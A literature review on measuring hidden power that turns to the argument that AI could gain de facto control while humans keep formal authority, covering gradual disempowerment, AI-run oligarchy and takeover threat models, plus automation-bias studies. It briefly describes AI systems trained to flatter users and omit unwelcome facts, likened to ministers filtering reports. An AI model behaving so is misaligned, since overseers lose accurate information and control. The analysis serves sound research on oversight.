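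Daron Acemoglu, Tarek Hassan and Ahmed Tahoun applied the idea to Egypt in *The Power of the Street* (2018), one of the few studies to measure the de facto power of ordinary people directly. After mass protests brought down President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, his party, the army and the Muslim Brotherhood competed for power, each with its own connected companies. On days when more people protested in Cairo's Tahrir Square, firms connected to whichever group was in power lost value relative to unconnected firms. A crowd of 500,000 was associated with a relative loss of about 0.8 per cent. Firms connected to rival groups showed no such effect. Discontent on Twitter predicted protests but had no separate effect on share prices, which suggests that investors were responding to the protests themselves.

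Share prices reflect investors' beliefs, which can be wrong. More importantly, they do not show who has power over whom. A businessman whose fortune depends on the president may control the president, or may have to do whatever the president asks. Fisman's Indonesian figures measure the value of a businessman's friendship with Soeharto, and Soeharto was mostly the one who could end it.

### Family ties at elections

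In *Politician Family Networks and Electoral Outcomes* (2017), Cesi Cruz, Julien Labonne and Pablo Querubin used marriage ties between families to look for political power in the Philippines. Filipinos usually carry their mother's maiden name as a middle name, so a full name shows that two families intermarried. The researchers mapped these ties using data on more than 20 million people in 15,000 villages. They then scored each family by its centrality, which is high when a family has many ties to other well-connected families.

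Central families produced a disproportionate share of candidates, and their candidates received more votes. This held after controlling for wealth, membership of the historical elite and earlier election victories. There is also evidence that central families can more easily exchange favours for votes, since relatives in each village can hand out help and know who needs it.

The network may be a result of power, because other families want to marry into a successful one. A central candidate may also win without any favours, because more voters know her and can judge her character. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to see whether people who get help from a candidate's relatives are more likely to vote for her, which is much harder to observe than a surname.

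### Whose opinions become law

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence over a whole government. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. They estimated support for each change among people at the middle of the income range and at the 90th percentile, and recorded whether the government made it within four years.

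Gilens and Page found that the US government adopted a policy change about 18 per cent of the time when about one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. After controlling for the opinions of the affluent and the positions of organized interest groups, they found that the opinions of people with middle incomes made almost no difference. Journalists summed this up by calling the United States an oligarchy.

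The main objection is that the rich and the middle class mostly wanted the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, reanalyses the same data and finds that majorities of both groups took the same side on about 90 per cent of the questions. These cases cannot show which group has more influence, because both win or lose together. On the other 185 questions, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few cases.

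Gilens and Page can reasonably reply that counting wins treats a narrow disagreement of 51 per cent against 49 like a wide one, whereas their method uses the size of the gap. But their method has to separate the effects of two groups' opinions, and because those opinions usually move together, its estimates are sensitive to small errors in the data. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the method could show the middle class having little influence even if it had a good deal. Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard reviewed the research in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* and found that results vary considerably between studies.

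Gilens and Page's evidence also covers only proposals that pollsters asked about, so it omits the issues that most concerned Bachrach and Baratz. And people at the 90th percentile of income, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012, are not an elite like a few families with large estates. If billionaires have most of the influence, the survey data can show it only to the extent that billionaires agree with well-paid professionals.

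### Asking people who know the country

Researchers can also ask experts. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several thousand experts to rate countries and usually aims for at least five experts per question for each country. One question concerns how far political power depends on wealth. Ratings range from 0, where the wealthy have a virtual monopoly on power, to 4, where they have no more of it than anyone else. A statistical model adjusts for experts who are stricter than others.

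Experts know things that no database records, such as whose phone calls a minister returns. But they also know how policy turned out, and this can affect their ratings. If they rate the rich as powerful in a country because it taxes them lightly, a researcher can't use those ratings as evidence that the power of the rich keeps their taxes low.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised a related doubt in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). Expert ratings suggested that democracy was declining around the world, but more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little decline. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Researchers connected with V-Dem replied that objective indicators miss the subtler ways in which governments weaken their opponents. Both sides could be partly right. A study that relies on ratings should at least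 use experts who did not know the outcome it wants to explain, though this is seldom possible for past events.

### Findings that would count against hidden power

A claim of hidden power is useful only if some finding could prove it wrong. The right-hand column of the table lists such a finding for each method.

| Method | What it observes | What it assumes | What would count against a claim of hidden power |
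|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing which issues arise | When similar places take up the same problem | The problem is equally serious in each place | The issue arises as soon in the town with one dominant employer as elsewhere |
| A change in secrecy or enforcement | Votes, or asset prices, before and after | Nothing else affected the more controlled places differently | People vote the same way when nobody can see their ballot |
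| Differences in competition among rulers | Schooling, health and land rights in places with more or fewer rivals | The number of rivals has no link to other causes of prosperity | Places with a single ruling family do as well as places with several |
| Share prices of connected firms | Gains and losses when a patron's position changes | Investors know who has connections, and connected firms are otherwise similar | Connected firms lose no more than others when the patron may fall |
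| Family networks | Marriage ties and votes | Power did not create the ties | Central candidates do no better than others with the same wealth and record |
| Opinions and policy | Whose preferences the government follows | Surveys cover the important issues, and the groups disagree often enough | The rich win no more often than chance when the groups disagree |
| Expert ratings | Informed judgements of who has influence | Experts do not infer power from the outcome | Ratings made before the outcome fail to predict it |

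## The argument that AI could gain de facto power while humans keep legal authority

A Chilean landlord who controlled his workers' votes still needed those workers to bring in the harvest. Governments also need ordinary people, as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this need is much of the reason governments and markets serve people, and that advanced AI could end it. People might then keep their votes and property but gradually lose most of the influence these give them, without machines seizing power.

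### What happens when institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence large institutions in two ways. They do so openly when they vote, strike and boycott companies. They also have influence because institutions depend on their work, and an institution that treats them badly enough stops functioning. A government that ruins its people loses tax revenue, and soldiers may refuse to fire on their neighbours. Even a dictator needs human police. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no state has ever existed without it.

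Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that such needs helped make states more inclusive. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. They contrast this with the rentier state, which relies on income from oil or similar sources. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and has less reason to listen to everyone else.

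AI could let many more states operate with little reliance on their citizens' work. Suppose a government collects 100 in tax, of which 80 comes from people's work and spending and 20 from companies that employ almost nobody. If a tenth of the people stop working in protest, the government loses about 8. If people later supply only 5 of the 100, it loses 0.5 from the same protest. Automated weapons and surveillance would also reduce the number of people who could refuse an order.

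AI could gain de facto power without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase may lose customers to a faster competitor, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. Suppose 1,000 organizations could each gain 5 by handing decisions to AI, but each handover weakens human control and so leaves every organization worse off by 0.01. The first organization to do it comes out 4.99 ahead, but if all of them do it, each gains 5 and loses 10. This is Olson's collective action problem, and here it works against the people who want to keep control.

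Elections could continue and politicians would still pass laws, but they would rely on AI systems to recommend and draft those laws and to interpret existing ones. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but have little say. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

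The argument assumes that AI will eventually do almost all work better or more cheaply than people. Its historical premise has only partial support. Scheve and Stasavage's finding that wars of mass mobilization raised taxes on the rich fits it well, but Lizzeri and Persico's account of Britain does not, because part of the elite there had its own reasons to want a larger electorate. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still needs its people's work. A state that no longer needs its citizens may be unlikely to grant them new rights, but it may also find it hard to take away those they already have.

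### Formal authority without influence

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) predicts that people will keep the vote and formal authority while automated systems make the decisions that matter. In Sahoo's account, AI-run information systems draw attention to visible crises, and institutions move money and analysts away from slower problems. Human deliberation starts to look like an expensive delay, and officials lose the skills they would need to challenge the systems' recommendations.

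In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures come from equations that Sahoo chose, not from observations of any government, so they show at most that the mechanism is consistent and are little evidence of how fast it would work.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that formal authority could outlast effective influence, but under their stricter test, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. Delegation alone does not meet this test. For example, a hospital that lets software schedule its operations has lost little if its managers can change the software's goals or replace it. So it matters less how many decisions AI makes than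 whether people with the legal right to change the arrangement could actually do so.

### How ministers governed for Chinese emperors

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) looks for the same gap between legal authority and actual power in imperial China. The emperor had the final right to decide, which Niu calls *auctoritas*. But he could not see the provinces for himself or read every report, so the officials who handled the documents acquired much of the practical capacity to govern, or *potestas*. Niu draws a different mechanism from each of three dynasties.

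Under the Qin, the chancellor Zhao Gao wanted to revolt but was unsure the court would support him, so he presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse and some said it was a deer, and Zhao Gao later had the last group prosecuted. Everyone could see it was a deer, but the officials now knew they could be punished for contradicting the chancellor, so the emperor could no longer learn the truth by asking them.

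After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to reach their commanders faster than the regular civil service allowed. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Suppose 100 reports arrive, ten of them about a famine, and the emperor has time to read 20. If the order were random, on average he would read two of the famine reports. If the eunuchs put all ten at the bottom, he may approve a military campaign without knowing that people are starving, even though nobody has forged anything.

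In 1380 the Ming dynasty's Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chancellor in order to hold all executive power himself. There was too much paperwork for one man, and a Grand Secretariat developed to help. Its members attached a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own. According to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Suppose an emperor values the time and effort of writing his own reply at 10 units. He then has no reason to replace a draft that he expects to be 9 units worse than his own. If the secretaries slant 1,000 drafts a year by that much, he loses 9,000 units a year, even though he never has a good reason to reject any single draft.

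Niu sees modern versions of all three. Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings, which can teach a system to agree with its user, so that unwelcome facts go unmentioned. Search software selects the few documents that a system will use to answer a question. And a fluent draft takes much less effort to approve than to check. (Niu's comparison of recorded AI failures across countries is a separate and more tentative argument.)

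These are three selected episodes, and they come from histories by later scholar-officials. Ouyang Xiu wrote about the Tang eunuchs' power roughly 150 years after the dynasty fell, and scholar-officials seldom had much sympathy for eunuchs. The cases also differ in how well they fit AI. Zhao Gao was plotting, whereas the Ming drafts would have shifted power even if every secretary had been loyal.

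In 1380 the emperor abolished the most powerful office under him, which shows that his legal authority was real. But he still had more documents than he could read, so other officials soon took over its role. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had changed who his subordinates were without raising his own chance of being informed.

### Whether ownership would protect people

Even if people lose influence over government, they might live well as owners. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), pointed out that the aristocracy lost power during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off and most other people gained. He thinks that AI systems with their own goals could likewise trade peacefully with humans. Someone in the discussion asked what people could sell if machines did everything better, and the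 reply was that they could live off the land, businesses and investments they still owned, as retired people do. Every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet the law protects most of them.

One objection was that AI systems might earn better returns than people and end up with nearly all the capital. Suppose people start with 95 per cent of the world's wealth and earn 5 per cent a year, while AI systems own the other 5 per cent and earn 15 per cent a year. After 40 years people are seven times as rich as before, but they own only a third of the total. Whether that is a disaster depends on whether one cares about living standards or control. People could also hire AI systems to manage their money and earn the higher return themselves, but they might then keep legal ownership while the AI systems made the real decisions, as can happen with an emperor and his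 secretaries.

Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that humanity could not remain in charge as a class of rentiers. His main historical example, as Kulveit and colleagues summarize it, is also the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs because so much of the new wealth arose elsewhere. Millidge and Barnett therefore largely agree about what happened, but Barnett emphasizes that the aristocrats stayed comfortable, while Millidge emphasizes that they stopped running the country. The change was slow, however. Berlinski and colleagues found that the reform of 1867 did not reduce the aristocracy's role in Parliament, so ownership and status may protect an old elite for several generations.

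Pensioners also have protections that humanity might lack. They vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a small group of "legacy humans" might formally own an enormous machine economy without producing anything or making its decisions, and that it wasn't clear their property rights would hold in practice. He added that they would not necessarily lose out, since keeping people alive would be very cheap.

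Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* proposes recreating the pensioners' protection by letting AI systems own property. They would then have something to lose if the legal system collapsed, and they would hesitate to take what humans own because they would fear being next once seizure became normal. In the 2026 AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi argues that AI systems would come to rely on a property system they shared with people.

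Land reform is a problem for this argument. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea took land from their landlords, yet private property survived for everyone else. Owners can evidently tolerate the expropriation of one group if they believe their own property is safe. AI systems might single out humans more easily than people single out landlords. Assadi's proposal would work better if humans and AI systems owned so much jointly that nobody could take one group's property without damaging the other's.

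### Power over people and power to do things

An AI system can become more powerful without anyone becoming less so. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates power over someone, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things. A scientist who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can do more as well. So AI's growing abilities do not imply that people will lose theirs. The argument needs a further step, for example that AI and people want the same limited land, or that AI uses its abilities to control people.

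Bales also distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power. They could come under illegitimate control (domination), lose the capacity to build a decent life (incapacitation), or lose their influence over the direction of civilization (disenfranchisement). Prosperous owners with no say in government would suffer only disenfranchisement. Barnett's reply is mostly about incapacitation, but Kulveit and colleagues also worry about disenfranchisement, so a good answer to one worry may not address the other.

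Bales is mainly concerned with AI systems that actively seize power, but one of his points also applies to a gradual loss of human power. He argues that an AI system would have a reason to control people only if it were strong enough to do so and still needed their work or feared their interference. A much more capable system might neither need people nor fear them. Kulveit and colleagues draw a gloomier conclusion from the same premise, since they think people are safe largely because they are useful. Bales accepts in a footnote that if people were useless, AI would have one less reason not to harm them. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

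### If a few people gain the power

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks a small group of people may be the ones who gain power. In an interview recorded in December 2025, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi that anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon needs many other people to cooperate. With enough AI workers, a few people could do these things without that cooperation. They could also turn money into labour much faster than a billionaire can today, because copying an AI system takes only more computing power.

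In Hadshar's illustration, the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates using biased AI systems run by technology companies, so the candidates tend to approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the largest payments wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The scenario resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's captured democracy, where citizens also value what the government provides but do not choose the economic institutions.

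Qureshi objected that people would not give up rights they had spent decades fighting for, and that past dictatorships eventually fell. Hadshar does not expect Americans to lose the vote. She replied that the dictatorships in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had strong rivals, which a single dominant power would not have. She also suggested that AI might one day enforce agreements between powerful groups permanently, though she is unsure whether that will be technically possible.

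The historical evidence applies much more directly to Hadshar's version than to one in which AI systems gain control. Her oligarchs, like the planters, are a small, rich group with a common interest in keeping their position. Her version could also lead to the other, if a few owners used AI to escape their dependence on everyone else and then found that they could not check what their own systems were doing.

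### What the planters had and AI systems may lack

Planters in the South kept enough de facto power to reverse much of the change in the law, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario the law stays the same while de facto power shifts to AI. The Southern evidence therefore supports only part of their argument. It shows that a legal right to vote can be worth very little when other people control jobs, violence and the counting of ballots. It does not show that power passes easily to newcomers. If anything, it shows that people who already have land, offices and connections can be very hard to displace, and in the AI scenario those people are human.

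Planters shared an interest in cheap labour, but AI systems need not have any common aim. Bales points out that a system advising on one share purchase within the next minute gains nothing by controlling a government, while one trying to make as much money as possible forever might. He considers it an open question whether future systems will have such open-ended goals. Copies of the same system may behave alike, which could have some of the effects of a shared interest, but rival companies will give their systems conflicting tasks.

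Planters organized through a political party, family ties and armed allies. Hadshar expects AI systems to coordinate more easily than people and in larger numbers. In the gradual version of the argument, AI systems don't need to coordinate, because people hand over one task after another for their own reasons. Most resistance to taking those tasks back would also come from people, such as managers who had already dismissed the staff who did the work.

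Planters owned land. An AI system generally cannot legally own anything, though it may control a great deal, as an estate manager does for an absent owner. The owner can dismiss the manager if he understands the accounts and can find a replacement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership, partly to keep AI influence from growing, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps because companies would have strong reasons to evade them. Assadi's proposal would instead let AI systems own assets, giving them the planters' most important advantage. Part of the AI systems' power would then be de jure, and humans would no longer hold all legal authority.

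Planters set out to regain control and left evidence such as attacks on officials and falsified votes. If AI gains control because each delegation seems sensible, there may be no bribes or threats to find. Researchers would have to look for other evidence, such as whether an office could still do its work after switching off an AI system.

Rulers and their ministers are a closer precedent, since the ruler's legal position stayed the same while someone else did more of the governing. Duvenaud's example is the monarch who once had absolute power and became a figurehead. In England, this was closer to a takeover than to an unnoticed drift. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and Parliament replaced James II in 1688, so later kings who gave way peacefully knew what could happen if they did not. The Ming secretaries are better examples of gradual change, as are the party officials Michels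 described, under whom members lost control without any change in the rules. But ministers and party officials were human, so they grew old, lived in the society they governed, and could be dismissed or executed, all of which limited how far they could drift from everyone else's interests.

### If work no longer gives people leverage

Acemoglu and Robinson's model can represent the loss that Kulveit and Hadshar describe as a fall in ω, the citizens' capacity to organize. This capacity depends partly on the threat to stop working, so it would tend to be lower if employers no longer needed workers. The citizens would still have η, the advantage that votes give them in a democracy.

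The two-family example shows what the model then predicts. In the table, every possible value of ω falls by the same amount, and everything else stays the same, including η at 2. The sizes of these falls are invented.

| Fall in ω | Each family spends, democracy | Each family spends, nondemocracy | Families win, democracy | Families win, nondemocracy | Time spent as a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
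| None | 1.20 | 0.20 | 81.7% | 81.7% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 82.0% | 86.5% | 14% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 5% |

In a democracy, a moderate fall in ω hardly changes how often the families win, but they need less money to reach the odds at which they stop spending. With a larger fall, they spend nothing and still win more often than before. A researcher tracking bribes and campaign money would see both decline and might conclude that the elite had lost interest in politics.

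AI could also push ω the other way. Hadshar thinks coordination tools might make large groups more powerful than ever, at least while people still have some economic leverage. If that effect outweighed the loss of leverage at work, the families in the example would have to spend more to keep the same odds.

The table also assumes that R, the elite's gain from repressing labour, stays fixed, which may be unrealistic. An elite that needs no workers gains nothing from low wages, so it might lose interest in controlling everyone else, just as planters had less to fight for once machines picked the cotton. But it would still want to keep its profits, and voters without wages would probably want to tax them. If avoiding that tax were worth as much to the elite as cheap labour had been, R would not fall, and the elite would be fighting to withhold the only source of income most people had left.

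## What studies of human sign-off on AI decisions have found

Many people already approve what AI systems propose, so researchers can test part of the gradual disempowerment argument now. Suppose a loan officer approves 100 software recommendations, and ten of them are wrong. She may not have looked at them, or she may have looked but lacked the knowledge to spot the errors. Or the bank may discover the errors later but be unable to return to its old way of lending because it has dismissed everyone who could assess a loan by hand.

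There is good evidence that people accept wrong AI output, some evidence that they could not have told it was wrong, and almost none that they could not reverse it. Writers on AI often treat these as one finding, but the remedies differ. For example, paying a loan officer to check AI decisions more carefully would help only if she could spot the errors.

### Why employees may stop checking

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority by having an AI investigate projects in place of the superior. The AI finds the best project with probability E, and the employee finds a project with probability e. If the AI has the final say, the employee's choice goes ahead only when he has found something and the AI has not, which happens with probability (1−E)e. His effort matters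 less as the AI improves, so he puts in less. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the organization and the employee's favourite is worth 90. With the cost of effort that Athey and colleagues use in their example, he is informed with probability 1−E:

| AI informed (E) | Employee informed | Employee's choice goes ahead | Average value to the organization |
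|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 56% | 75.6 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 72.5 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 6% | 80.6 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 1% | 90.9 |

With these numbers, an AI that finds the best project half of the time leaves the organization worse off than having no AI. An organization that can't get a nearly perfect system might therefore choose a weaker one. If the employee has the final say, the organization might choose an AI biased towards projects he dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid relying on it. If his effort hardly responds to the AI's quality, a better AI is always worth having. The basic model is also more favorable to AI than real life, because its AI gives either the right answer or none, so it never makes a confident mistake.

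*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task himself, pass on the AI's answer unchecked, or check it first. In its standard example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time on his own and the AI 65 per cent. He gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so doing the task himself is worth 4.5 minus his effort, while passing on the AI's answer is worth 3.1. If he is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile, he does all the work himself when the effort is 1.3 and hands all of it to the AI when the effort is 1.5. That small difference in effort lowers his success rate by 10 percentage points. The organization would rather he did the work, because it loses more from a failure than he does.

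So people may stop checking for sensible reasons, as the Ming emperors probably did with their secretaries' drafts. Huang and colleagues show that stronger incentives or a better AI will not always fix this and can sometimes leave the institution worse off. Neither paper measures how real employees behave, though Huang and colleagues add an illustration with real data.

### How often people overrule wrong advice

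Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. It includes following bad advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In one of the largest recent experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. Those participants opened the chatbot on about half of the puzzles.

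| Experiment | Condition | Followed the chatbot when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (359 people) | Standard | 79.8% |
| Study 2 (485 people) | No time limit | 74.6% |
| | 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% |
| Study 3 (450 people) | No payment or feedback | 80.0% |
| | Payment and immediate feedback | 57.7% |

The percentages cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, and they overstate its influence because some people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. In the first study, people without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. People with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 per cent against 65), although the chatbot was wrong about half of the time.

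More time did not help in Shaw and Nave's second study. Earlier research on time is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Effort seems to matter more consistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer.

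Explanations are a common remedy for automation bias, but according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, they do not consistently reduce it and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The most effective remedy in Shaw and Nave's experiments was to give people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and tell them immediately whether they were right. This roughly doubled how often people overruled the chatbot when it was wrong, from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. Few officials who approve AI recommendations get feedback that quickly, and some never learn whether a decision was right.

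Results from low-stakes puzzles may not apply to professionals. One survey, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found none. Experts can still show the bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. Wrong suggestions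 were unusually common and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the figures are not a good guide to how often hospitals make such mistakes.

### Whether people could have judged the advice

A person who accepts a wrong answer may still have been able to spot the error. In Shaw and Nave's first study, wrong advice lowered accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, so it misled people on about 14 puzzles in 100 that they would otherwise have got right. On about 54 others, people would have been wrong without the chatbot too, so accepting its answer may show only that they couldn't solve the puzzle.

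Even this probably understates what people can do. In the third study, payment and feedback raised the share of puzzles that people solved without the chatbot from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. Some of those who seemed unable to judge the answer had not tried hard enough. Without good incentives, it is hard to tell inability from lack of effort in an experiment.

Fluent AI advice can also make people less aware of how little they know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a 2026 experiment in which researchers chose a model that was usually wrong on the questions they asked. Without AI, participants said they did not know 44 per cent of the time and answered correctly 27 per cent of the time. With AI, these figures fell to 3 and 9 per cent. Paying participants raised them only to 8 and 16 per cent.

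People defer to AI more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This supports the worry that officials will be unable to judge advice on, say, the effects of a tax over twenty years. But the puzzles and mammograms in these experiments had known right answers, so the results don't show what would happen if an AI were right more often than any expert and nobody could check it. Overruling such an AI might usually be a mistake, so a low rate of overruling would no longer be a sign of poor oversight.

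### What people hand over in everyday use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what people bring to a chatbot themselves, rather than questions chosen by experimenters. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A conversation rarely reveals all of this, so they mostly counted conversations that could cause disempowerment.

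| Category | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

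Severe cases are rare, but at the rate for distorted beliefs, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. In the cases of distorted actions, people sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted, then regretted it.

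People who had adopted false beliefs rated their conversations more favourably than average, which suggests that many did not notice. Those who showed signs of distorted value judgements or actions gave lower ratings, probably because they regretted what they did. The favourable ratings are better evidence that people fail to judge AI output than the number of drafts they accept, because a person can reasonably send a message someone else wrote. Sharma and colleagues stress that deference is not in itself disempowerment.

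Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation alone, so they did not count regret that came later or went unmentioned, and the true rates are probably higher. The models that classified the conversations and two of the four researchers are from Anthropic. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, but the researchers can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of user who leaves a rating had changed. Most of the conversations also concern private life, where nobody signs off on a decision for an institution.

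### Fewer recorded failures in digitized states

If officials stop checking AI output, fewer AI failures might become public. Niu looked for this pattern in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a public database of AI incidents and a United Nations index of online government services. When a country's index rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any incident there the next year fell by about 10 percentage points. Niu sees this as possible evidence that digitized administrations absorb failures before the public hears of them.

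The simplest alternative explanation is that states with better online services have fewer failures. They may buy better systems, test them more carefully and correct errors sooner. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule this out, because a government that solves its problems and one that hides them leave the same public record. The statistical link is also weak, with 80 observations and a margin of error that runs from roughly no change to a fall of 20 points. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a count of failures that does not depend on publicity, such as one from auditors who recheck a random sample of decisions in each country.

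Niu cites two scandals in highly digitized states as a reason for suspicion. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits, and Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients. In both countries, harm built up for a long time before it became a major public issue. Niu chose these cases because they went wrong, so they show that a lack of public controversy can hide serious harm, but not how often it does.

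### Whether people could reverse the decision

The two scandals also show that a decision can be much harder for the person it affects to reverse than for the state. Dutch case officers had the authority to review each file, but in practice the presumption of guilt was almost impossible to overcome once the algorithm had flagged someone. In Australia, welfare recipients had to disprove debts that the system had calculated. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry and an Australian royal commission eventually exposed the errors. Both states had kept the power to change course but used it late, and people had written the rules that made the decisions so hard to challenge.

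Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied a different limit. An organization that buys a commercial AI system can change its prompts, but not the values the vendor trained into it. Park gave models 20 business dilemmas and tested whether a legitimate change in circumstances, such as a crisis, could reverse their recommendations. In one model with public weights, the version trained in the vendor's values was much less able to change its recommendation than the version before that training. Leading commercial models were about as rigid as the trained version, or more so.

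Suppose a hospital's managers want their AI system to put speed before caution during an epidemic, but it keeps recommending caution. They can't easily change the recommendation, but they can reject it, switch vendors or train their own model. Park's result therefore concerns control over advice, and a manager who accepts such advice without checking it is still free to reject it.

People would be unable to stop using an AI system if they had lost the skill to work without it. Shaw and Nave cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who had repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies became worse at the examination without it. Of these findings, this one comes closest to showing irreversible dependence, but a hospital could presumably retrain its doctors. An organization could test how dependent it is by switching its AI off for a week and recording which work stopped.

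### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered when human sign-off is enough to keep a decision from counting as automated. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. EU data protection law generally forbids fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and consent. Where a contract or consent allows them, the person can still demand that a human reconsider the decision.

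Under the ruling, a lender's formal right to decide no longer settles who made the decision, which brings the law closer to Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority. Without the ruling, SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, while the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. But courts must still judge how heavily a lender relies on a score. A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score may be following it blindly, or may have checked each file and agreed. Cases where the score was plainly wrong would be better evidence, because a lender that checked the file would probably have disagreed with the score. Shaw and Nave made their chatbot give wrong answers for the same reason.

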